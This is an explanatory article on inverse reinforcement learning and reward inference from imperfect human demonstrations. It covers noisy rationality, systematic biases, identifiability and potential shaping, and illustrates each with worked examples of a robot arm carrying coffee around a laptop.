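# Learning intended behavior from demonstrators who cannot say what they want

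## What does it mean to learn what people want from what they do?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a system learns how to behave by observing people. Engineers use it when they cannot write down the goal. Chess has an obvious score for a win, a draw and a loss, but cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has none, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) points out with an example from earlier robotics work. The paper surveys two fields that grew up around this problem. Economists have long estimated people's preferences from their choices over time, which they call dynamic discrete choice. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function (a numerical statement of the goal) from observed behavior. The demonstrator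 is the person the system observes, whether skilled or not. The intent is what that person wants to happen, which may differ from what they do.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, with an open laptop in between. The owner wants the arm to go around the laptop, not over it, but has never said so. This task comes from an experiment in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). Twelve people took hold of a robot arm gripping a cup of coffee and guided it from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to just above a table. The researchers told participants which aspect of the motion to care about, so that they could check the inference against a known answer. A robot in someone's kitchen would have to infer what the person wants from the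 motion alone, without a known answer to check against.

### Why people do not simply say it

Part of the trouble is that people who do something well often cannot list what they do, because their skill is tacit. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and compared their words with a full list of steps. On average, the experts left out 51% of the action steps and 73% of the decision steps. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. Structured interviews raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%, which still left out a third of the procedure. The study was small, with three teachers and one procedure, but the teachers left out steps even when they were trying to explain the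 procedure to students who needed to learn it.

People notice other wants only when something violates them. The owner may discover the rule about the laptop only when a full cup passes over the keyboard. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) build a learning method on this pattern. They assume that when people push a robot arm, they often do so on purpose because they believe the robot is doing something wrong, such as tilting the mug or carrying it too far above the table.

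Limited attention adds to the problem even when demonstrators know everything they want. In a recent version of the coffee task, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) required the mug to stay upright, stay low, and keep away from both the laptop and the person. Someone who guides the arm while focusing on the first two requirements may well neglect the others, and the robot then learns little about them, or learns something false.

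One could still ask the owner afterwards, "Why did you go that way?" People answer such questions fluently, but sometimes wrongly. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most people didn't think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum until Maier casually set a cord swinging. They then typically did so within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants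 had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint instead.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices from general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing the actual process. They also said they had chosen situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. The strongest contrary evidence is in Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those from models fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. A sample of decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for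 homes. Paid observers who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did.

So people can know a good deal about their own preferences. But Morris and colleagues showed participants the nine attributes in a table, and think it plausible that less explicit attributes are harder to report. Participants in the stocking study had no list with "position" on it. The laptop's owner could probably say how much it matters that the cup stays away from the laptop, but someone would have to know to ask.

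### The vocabulary of decisions

IRL takes its terms from the mathematics of sequential decisions. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next: the arm's joint angles and speeds, and the positions of the cup and the laptop. An action is something the arm can do in a given state, such as one small movement of its joints. A policy is a rule that determines which action the arm takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action.

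A reward function gives each outcome or action a number, higher for what the person wants more. Robotics researchers often build it from features, which are measurable aspects of behavior such as distance from a laptop. They multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Learning the intent then means learning the weights, such as a large weight on distance from the laptop and zero on distance from an apple on the table.

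A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps from now counts for γ^t of its value, so with γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its value. The best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Regret is how far another behavior's expected total falls below the best policy's. If going around the laptop is worth 1 and going over it is worth 0, a robot that goes over it has a regret of 1.

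### Copying the motion or inferring the goal

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which doesn't involve rewards. A learning system receives pairs of states and actions and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state, much as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. This doesn't require assuming that the demonstrator's actions were good. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead estimates a reward function that would account for the actions, then computes a policy that does well on that reward.

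As long as the laptop stays where it was during the demonstrations, a cloned policy and a learned reward for distance from the laptop may produce the same motion. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the cloned policy may steer the cup along the old curve, which now passes straight over the keyboard. A robot with the learned reward can plan a new path. In a similar case from Losey and colleagues, a person corrects a robot arm to stay closer to one table, and a robot that learned a reward from this correction will also move closer to a second table.

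Rawat and Rust describe two cases outside robotics where researchers inferred preferences from behavior. In the first, economists studied Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied little, so there is no data on how Danes behave under a low one. The economists estimated car buyers' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then computed what they would do under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on gasoline left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. In the second, researchers used IRL on 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

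Cloning can do well without inferring what the demonstrator wants if the demonstrations already cover the situations that will come up. Rawat and Rust make the same point about economics, where models without preferences can predict some effects of new policies if past policies varied enough. IRL also requires an assumption about how people turn wants into actions, and even if that assumption is right, several reward functions can fit the same behavior.

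### Noisy rationality

That assumption is the behavioral model. The crudest one holds that the demonstrator always picks the best option, in which case a single clumsy movement would count as proof against the person's actual wants. Most work on reward learning uses a softer rule, noisy rationality (also Boltzmann rationality), under which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

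P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β sets how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the person picks the better one with probability 0.62 when β is 0.5, 0.88 when β is 2, and 0.99 when β is 5. Each observed choice is therefore stronger evidence of which option has the higher reward when β is higher.

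Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula from the modest assumption that the person's choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best reward. Of all the ways of choosing that satisfy this assumption, the formula describes the most random, which adds no further assumptions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that two different explanations of the person's behavior also lead to the formula. In the economists' explanation, the person always picks what is best at that moment, but each option carries a random bonus or penalty that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning explanation, the person deliberately mixes actions because variety itself adds some reward. Given a particular bell-like distribution for the hidden bonuses and matching scales, both explanations produce the same choice probabilities,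 and no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them. If the owner once carries the cup over the laptop, the robot cannot tell from the record whether this was random variation or whether the owner had a good reason that its sensors missed.

A single β treats all features alike, but people with limited attention may ignore some of them. Merker and colleagues keep the formula but give each feature its own β, set to zero if the person ignored that feature. Their method discards what the demonstrations suggest about the neglected features and asks the person to compare pairs of motions that differ in those features. In simulation, averaged over 20 set-ups, the motions that the learned weights ranked highest earned 13.0% more reward after five questions than those from a standard method that relies on the demonstrations throughout. A study with twelve people also found a clear gain,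 although the researchers told the system which feature was neglected.

### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons as choices

The formula requires a set of options, and Jeon and colleagues noticed that almost anything a person does around a robot can supply one. Their recipe has two ingredients. The first is the set of things the person could have done, whether or not anyone spelled it out. The second is a translation from each of those things into robot motion, because a reward function can score a motion but cannot score a shove or a sentence. For the coffee task it works out like this:

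| What the person does | Options the person had | Motion that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Guides the arm from shelf to table (demonstration) | Every path the arm could take | The path itself |
| Pushes the arm sideways on its way (correction) | Every push the person could give | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Picks the better of two motions (comparison) | The two motions | The motion picked |
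| Presses the off switch | Switching off, or doing nothing | The motion so far, then standing still |
| Tells the robot "Keep away from the laptop" | Every instruction the person might give | Any path that fits the words |

The recipe treats pressing the off switch as a choice, so the press not only stops the arm but also gives evidence that the person preferred a halted robot to whatever the robot was about to do. That evidence also applies to the next cup. Because every row ends in the same formula, a system can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided that they are independent once the reward is fixed. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes the same kind of combination for robot arms. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative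 at the start, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

The weak point of this approach is that the designer has to guess which options a demonstrator was choosing from, whereas the options in a comparison are visible to everyone. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

### One update by hand

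The laptop's owner guides the robot's arm once, moving the cup around the laptop. How much should that change the robot's estimate of what the owner wants? Under hypothesis A, the laptop matters, so going around it has reward 1 and going over it has reward 0. Under hypothesis B, only path length matters, so the rewards are reversed because going over is shorter. Let β be 2, and let each hypothesis start with a probability of 0.5.

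If A is true, the formula gives "around" a probability of e² ÷ (e² + 1), which is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. If B is true, the probability is 1 ÷ 8.39, or 0.12. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

P(A after one "around") = (0.5 × 0.88) ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

Each further "around" multiplies the odds of A against B by 7.39, and each "over" divides them by the same number. After three "around" and one "over", the odds are 7.39 × 7.39, or about 55 to 1, and the probability of A is 0.98. The one contrary demonstration lowers this probability but leaves A strongly favored. If β were infinite, the estimate would fail, because a perfect chooser never mixes the two routes and the four demonstrations would be impossible under both hypotheses. If we instead assumed that the person chooses less reliably, with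 β at 0.5, the same four demonstrations would raise the probability of A only to 0.73.

The estimate depends just as much on which options the owner had. Suppose a low shelf blocked the way over the laptop, so the owner could only go around. "Around" then has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and the estimate should stay at 0.5. A robot whose designer overlooked the shelf would still raise its estimate to 0.88.

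The formula accounts only for random errors around what the person wants. Suppose the owner cares about the laptop, but the arm is heavy and the short path is easier on the shoulder, so the owner moves the cup over the laptop all three times. With this systematic error, the same arithmetic gives B, the wrong hypothesis, a probability above 0.99.

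## How do people's demonstrations depart from what they want?

The owner with the sore shoulder made the same mistake three times, and each time the robot became more certain of the wrong answer. Random slips would occasionally send the cup over the laptop, but the route the owner wants would remain the most frequent one. Noisy rationality is designed to handle such slips. A systematic error, which goes in the same direction every time, can make a worse option the most frequent one, and more demonstrations then strengthen the wrong conclusion.

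### What the observer sees

People who plan only a few steps ahead miss rewards that are further away. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate such a person in a gridworld, a board where an agent moves from square to square. The short-sighted agent walks to a reward at the bottom of the board because a possibly larger one at the top is too far away for it to consider. A learner that assumes the agent is noisily rational concludes that the top reward can't be much larger. In the same way, an owner who steers the arm a hand's width at a time may not think of the laptop until the cup is already at the laptop's edge.

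Other people plan far ahead and then change their minds. Most would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, some take the $100. The discount factor γ from the previous section cannot produce this reversal. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), only discounting by a constant factor per step keeps preferences consistent over time. The paper's example is someone who buys a gym membership to exercise and then prefers to go home. An observer sees that the person paid for a membership and didn't exercise. A learner that assumes noisy rationality would have to conclude that the person wanted the membership itself or went home by mistake every evening.

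False beliefs are harder to spot because the behavior may be sensible given the belief. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner could conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines. It also can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Some false beliefs fade with practice, so the same person's early and late demonstrations may point to different goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves when a learner can infer the reward of someone who is still learning the task, and when this can't be guaranteed.

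Limited attention makes people's demonstrations inconsistent. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at varying distances, and a standard learner infers from this variation that the distance doesn't matter. But the demonstrations are equally consistent with the distance mattering a great deal and the person neglecting it.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to detect which features the robot is uncertain about. Their method compares how much each feature varies across the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where an agent does or doesn't optimize that feature. A language model supplies a first guess about which features people care about. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In simulation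 and in a study with a real robot arm, the method recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random requests or with more demonstrations alone.

This check would probably not detect the sore shoulder, because physical difficulty can make people do the wrong thing consistently. The distance from the laptop then varies very little, as it does when someone controls it carefully. Robot operators who take over from a policy also make errors, and so do people who rate language models' answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats the raters' bias as depending on the particular response.

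### Four demonstrations from someone who steers badly

Suppose an owner wants the cup to go around the laptop but steers badly, so the robot sees three demonstrations that go over the laptop and one that goes around it. Starting from even odds with β at 2, as before, the robot ends with odds of 1 to 55 for hypothesis A (the laptop matters) against hypothesis B (only path length matters), so it gives A a probability of 0.02.

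The simplest remedy is to model the person as less rational. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) tested this in simulation and with real users. Overestimating people's rationality made the learned reward much worse, and fitting β to data on real choices helped even when the errors were systematic. In the coffee example, lowering β to 0.5 reduces the error by raising the probability of A from 0.02 to 0.27. But no positive β can raise it above 0.5 and correct the conclusion, because the formula always ranks the more frequent route higher.

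To do better, the robot needs a model of this particular error. Say it knows that people who want "around" but steer like this owner go "over" 75% of the time, while people who want "over" still manage it 88% of the time:

P(three "over", one "around" | A) ∝ 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.105

P(three "over", one "around" | B) ∝ 0.88³ × 0.12 = 0.082

The probability of A is now 0.105 ÷ (0.105 + 0.082), or 0.56. Each "over" is now very weak evidence for B, since both kinds of owner mostly go over, and the single "around" doubles the odds of A. If the owner continued in the same proportion for forty demonstrations, the probability of A would be 0.93 under this model and almost 0 under the standard model.

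The robot gets this right only because someone gave it the 75% figure. Researchers have tried to supply such knowledge in three ways: taking the form of the error from psychology, fitting the strength of the error to behavior, and learning the whole relationship between wants and actions from data.

### Temptation and ignorance

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made an early attempt at the first way in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They started from the idea that a model can predict behavior well without capturing what the person values, as with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. They modeled such people with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the person's impatience.

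Suppose a donut is worth 6, a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 10, the cafe is two steps beyond the donut store, and k is 1. Four steps before the store, the donut counts for 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 and the meal for 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43, so the walker heads for the cafe. At the store, the donut counts for 6 and the meal for only 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3, so the walker goes in. Evans and colleagues call this walker naive because he doesn't expect to change his mind. A sophisticated walker expects it and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

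The algorithm considers many possible walkers, each with its own restaurant preferences, beliefs about which places are open, impatience, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or consistent). It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed walks, then applies Bayes' rule as in the coffee example. In one test, the walker ended up at a donut store on two walks out of three and at the cafe on the third, by the long route. A model without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the third walk as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe.

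Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of 7 points either way. The walker was invented, so the test compared the algorithm with people's intuitions about someone else, not with a real person's wants. When 71 other people saw a single walk and knew nothing about the walker, they tended to explain it by a false belief or a plain preference rather than by temptation. For example, one walker who took the long way to the cafe might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The algorithm allows for this by assigning a probability to each of several explanations.

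### Limited attention and changing foresight

The second way assumes a form for the error and estimates its strength from behavior. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) do this for attention while driving. They assume that a driver first forms a picture of the scene that contains only some of the objects, then plans perfectly within that picture. In their model, drivers tend to choose pictures that lead to good plans and contain few objects. Each driver also has a habit of noticing or ignoring particular kinds of objects, which the model represents with one number per kind.

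In a small gridworld, a car earns 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, it slips sideways 40% of the time. A fully attentive driver avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drives over the first patch but not the second, and a driver with a strong habit drives over both.

A standard learner watching such a driver would look for a reward that makes ice attractive. Banerjee and colleagues gave standard IRL the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and fit the noise level and discount factor. The best fit was still poor. The simulated driver had visited two patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted policy visited mostly the first, behaved more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal. In this scene, none of the rewards available to the learner could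 reproduce behavior caused by a gap in attention.

The new method recovered the habits fairly well. Over 1,000 simulated drivers in the gridworld, it estimated the numbers for ice and cones reliably, but had trouble with parked cars. Ignoring a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers notice it almost regardless of habit, so their behavior reveals little about the habit. The researchers then placed 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. Each driver had different habits of attending to other vehicles' direction and motion, and the researchers recovered those habits from about 12 minutes of driving per driver. But the drivers were all simulated, and the method assumed that their rewards were known. Inferring both habits and rewards at once, as the case of the laptop owner requires, is harder.

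Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, study real people without assuming a known reward. They start from evidence that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Their data come from 52 people who crossed a simulated street and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway.

Kim and colleagues build on adversarial IRL, which trains a policy to act like people and a classifier to distinguish the policy's behavior from theirs, and derives the reward from the classifier. They train several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers, and uses a rough estimate of the rewards after that. Another network learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

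| Share of people's actions predicted in new episodes | Street crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioral cloning, which learns no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Among the methods that learn a reward, letting foresight vary within an episode clearly improved predictions, but it is less clear that it improved the reward itself. The rewards from the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 for street crossing and 0.86 for the highway, which is close to the correlation between separate training runs of the same method. Nobody knows what the participants wanted, so better predictions don't establish that the learned reward is closer to their intent.

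Kim and colleagues compared the foresight they inferred for each person with questionnaire answers. In the highway data, people whose inferred foresight changed more near other cars reported more motor impulsivity, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for task score. The link was weaker in the pedestrian data and not statistically significant. The highway measure also reproduced poorly across training runs, so inferred foresight is at best a rough measure of how an individual plans.

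### Why errors can be informative

If a robot knew exactly how people go wrong, would it still prefer to learn from someone who never does? Chan and colleagues expected so, and found that the answer is often no. They start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the best action available in it:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

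Here s is the present state, s′ a possible next state, P the probability of reaching it, and r the reward for that transition. Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. Replacing the maximum with a softer choice gives noisy rationality. Distorting P gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control, and distorting r gives an exaggerated fear of losses. A smaller γ, or fewer rounds of calculation, gives short-sightedness.

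Chan and colleagues simulated demonstrators with each kind of error in 20 small random decision problems and gave the learner the correct model of the error. With enough data, the learner inferred the reward better from demonstrators with at least one strength of each error than from perfectly rational ones, except when the error was the distorted view of gains and losses.

A driver's mistakes can reveal preferences that rational driving would not. A rational driver who has to merge does so between the same two cars whether they care a lot or a little about speed, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed pulls out to overtake and leaves the road, while one who cares less merges normally, so the observer can tell them apart. With four candidate rewards, watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead left the learner's uncertainty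 almost unchanged. Watching one who planned three steps ahead gave it about as much information as a truthful answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question.

Mutual information measures how much a person's behavior reduces uncertainty about their reward. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decision problems, rational behavior gives no information about the reward, while some irrational behavior identifies it completely. Even random noise can help. A perfect chooser always takes the cup around the laptop, whether the laptop matters a little or a lot. With β at 2, a noisy chooser goes around 88% of the time if the difference in reward is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 2, so a long record of choices can be used to estimate how much the laptop matters. Other errors make behavior less informative. The owner who steers badly goes over the laptop 75% of the time when wanting "around", and people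 who want "over" do so 88% of the time. These figures are so close that four demonstrations give very little evidence of which route the person wants, even with the right model.

The benefit depends on modeling the error correctly. When Chan and colleagues assumed that demonstrators with systematic errors were noisily rational, inference could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. The loss from this wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between kinds of error. The coffee example shows a similar loss. A robot that discarded all four demonstrations would leave the probability of the truth at 0.5, whereas the standard model lowers it to 0.02.

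A learner that assumed the right kind of error at the wrong strength, or confused two forms of short-sightedness, often still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The demonstrators were all simulated, each with a single known error, while a real person may be short-sighted, distracted and tired at once.

### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried the third way, in which nobody has to specify the error. They trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, which takes a map and a reward and produces behavior. The learner then infers the reward by adjusting it until the trained network's output matches the observed behavior.

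Inferring a person's reward from their behavior requires assumptions, because a sufficiently strange planner could turn any reward into any behavior. Shah and colleagues assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the learner knows the true reward for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first train a network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjust the planner and reward together. Without that first step, a perfect planner acting on the learned rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward on average.

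The experiment used random gridworlds of 14 by 14 squares, 8,000 demonstrated policies and twelve simulated demonstrators. Six of them were a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and an overconfident and an underconfident one. The other six were the same with random noise added. Averaging Shah and colleagues' results within each group gives the following percentages of the maximum reward:

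| Planner that the learner used | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on the demonstrator, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network adjusted to the demonstrator, assumed near-optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation of near-perfect planning, no network | 96% | 48% |

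Learning the planner was the safer choice when the learner didn't know what kind of demonstrator it had. The gain was largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the learned planner, given some known rewards, reached almost 99%, compared with about 76% when the network assumed noisy rationality. But the network planned imprecisely. For noise-free demonstrators, an exact calculation that ignored their biases did better than any network, even those that had learned the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the biases was smaller than the loss from using a network to plan, and recommended a middle ground between learned and assumed models of people.

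*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this loss by leaving out the planner. One network summarizes the task from a set of demonstrations, and a second uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Both learn from examples of behavior paired with known rewards. The method came close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark and also worked in simulated robot-arm tasks, some with very poor demonstrations. Because the method treats behavior as a sign of the goal rather than an attempt to reach it, it could in principle also learn from gestures.

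Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method makes the best possible use of the demonstrations if people behave the same way in training and in use. The training examples also need known rewards. Researchers can get these by assigning the goal, as Bobu and colleagues did when they told participants in the coffee experiment what to care about. But someone given a goal in a laboratory may attend to it more closely than the owner attends to the laptop at home, and the network would then learn the participant's errors instead of the owner's.

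## What can be recovered when the demonstrator's way of choosing is known?

Suppose a robot has the correct behavioral model of the laptop's owner and can watch the owner indefinitely. By counting how often the owner takes each action in each state, it can estimate the owner's policy to any desired precision. The true reward function is identifiable if this unlimited data would single it out. It usually isn't, because many reward functions produce the same policy. Some differences between these reward functions are harmless, but others can lead the robot to carry the cup over the laptop once something about the task changes.

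### Rewards that fit the same behavior

The simplest alternative explanation is that the owner wants nothing. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every route is optimal, including the one the owner took. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of watching a perfectly rational demonstrator can rule this out. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves the best behavior unchanged. Amin and Singh treat these two changes as harmless because this holds in every environment.

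Other ambiguities matter more. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Two explanations fit everything it does in this maze. Either only x is rewarding, or another square, y, is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through y whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. A maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4 can distinguish the two, because the agent would go to y if the second explanation were right.

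A noisily rational demonstrator reveals more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. Someone who wanted nothing would choose every action equally often, so a clear preference rules out the zero reward. If the robot also knows β, which measures how strongly the person favors better actions, it can work out the scale of the reward from how consistent the person's choices are. But the robot still can't tell when along the route the person receives the reward.

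### Moving reward from one step to another

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing the best behavior, called potential shaping. It gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state adds γ times its potential. Leaving it on the next step subtracts the full potential, but discounting multiplies that amount by γ, so the two cancel. Over a whole path, the total change is minus the potential of the starting state. This change is the same for every path from that state, so the differences in return between those paths stay the same.

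In a version of the coffee task with delayed rewards, going over the laptop gives an immediate reward of 1. Going around it takes two steps, with a reward of 0 for the first and 2 for the second. If the state in the middle of the detour has a potential of −10 and the other states have a potential of 0, the reward for the first step of the detour becomes 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the reward for the second becomes 2 + 10 = 12.

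| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Over" | 1 | 1 |
| "Around", first step | 0 | −9 |
| "Around", second step | 2 | 12 |
| Value of "around" at a discount factor of 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | −9 + 0.9 × 12 = 1.8 |
| Value of "around" at a discount factor of 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | −9 + 0.8 × 12 = 0.6 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, "around" is worth 1.8 and "over" is worth 1 under both rewards. With β at 2, the owner would choose "around" 83% of the time in either case, so more demonstrations wouldn't help the robot tell the two rewards apart. Which reward it picks matters if it then plans with a discount factor of 0.8. Under the true reward, "around" is still better, at 1.6 against 1. Under the shaped reward, "around" is worth only 0.6, so the robot carries the cup over the laptop.

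Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom of this kind there is. With n states and k actions, a reward for each action in each state consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers open, one per state. Cao and colleagues prove that for any observed policy π that gives every action some probability, one can choose any value v(s) for each state and find exactly one reward that fits:

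reward(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v(s′)

The average is over the states s′ that action a may lead to. Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward that depends only on how often the person takes each action. Under that reward, a careful planner acts just like someone who cares only about the present move. Behavior therefore shows how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

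Economists often supply the n missing numbers by assuming the reward of one action, which Kang calls an anchor action, in every state. They then measure the other rewards against it. Predictions about new conditions therefore depend on whether the assumed rewards are correct.

### What noise reveals

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, establish exactly which rewards remain possible under the standard behavioral models. They prove that noisily rational behavior determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which concerns random outcomes. Neither changes how policies rank in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, so with enough data the robot learns the correct ranking of all policies there. The result holds both for people who value each action as if they would act perfectly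 afterwards and for people who allow for their own later randomness.

A perfectly rational demonstrator reveals only which policies are best. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in a problem with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that share the same best policies but rank the rest differently. The robot can be sure of all the best policies only if the demonstrator shows every optimal action. If the left and right sides of the laptop are equally good and the owner always chooses the left, the robot can't tell that the right would do just as well.

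The rest of the ranking matters when the robot can't take the best option. Suppose a robot arm can go around the laptop, over it, or over the owner's lap, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A perfect chooser always goes around, so a robot whose joints can't manage that route can't learn from the demonstrations which of the other two is less bad. With β at 2, a noisy chooser goes around 86.7% of the time, over the laptop 11.7% and over the lap 1.6%. From these frequencies the robot can infer that the laptop route is better than the lap route, and by how much.

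When the robot knows how errors arise, it learns something from each one about an option that a perfect chooser would never take. This helps explain why, in Chan and colleagues' simulations, the robot often learned more from flawed demonstrators than from perfect ones.

### When the environment changes

The remaining ambiguity does no harm if the robot uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. But the robot learned a reward instead of copying the motion so that it could cope with change. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned in a single environment is not guaranteed to work in a changed one, whether the demonstrator was perfect or noisy.

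The distance between two rewards here runs from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, the largest possible difference. After any change in the dynamics, which are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, the rewards that fit the old behavior include some that are as much as 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, if the person's actions affect what happens next.

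A tiny change in the discount factor can matter this much because nothing limits the size of the potential. With a potential of −1,000 in the middle of the detour, the two steps give rewards of −900 and 1,002. At a discount factor of 0.9, "around" is still worth 1.8. At 0.899 it is worth about 0.8, which is less than going over the laptop, although its value under the true reward has barely changed.

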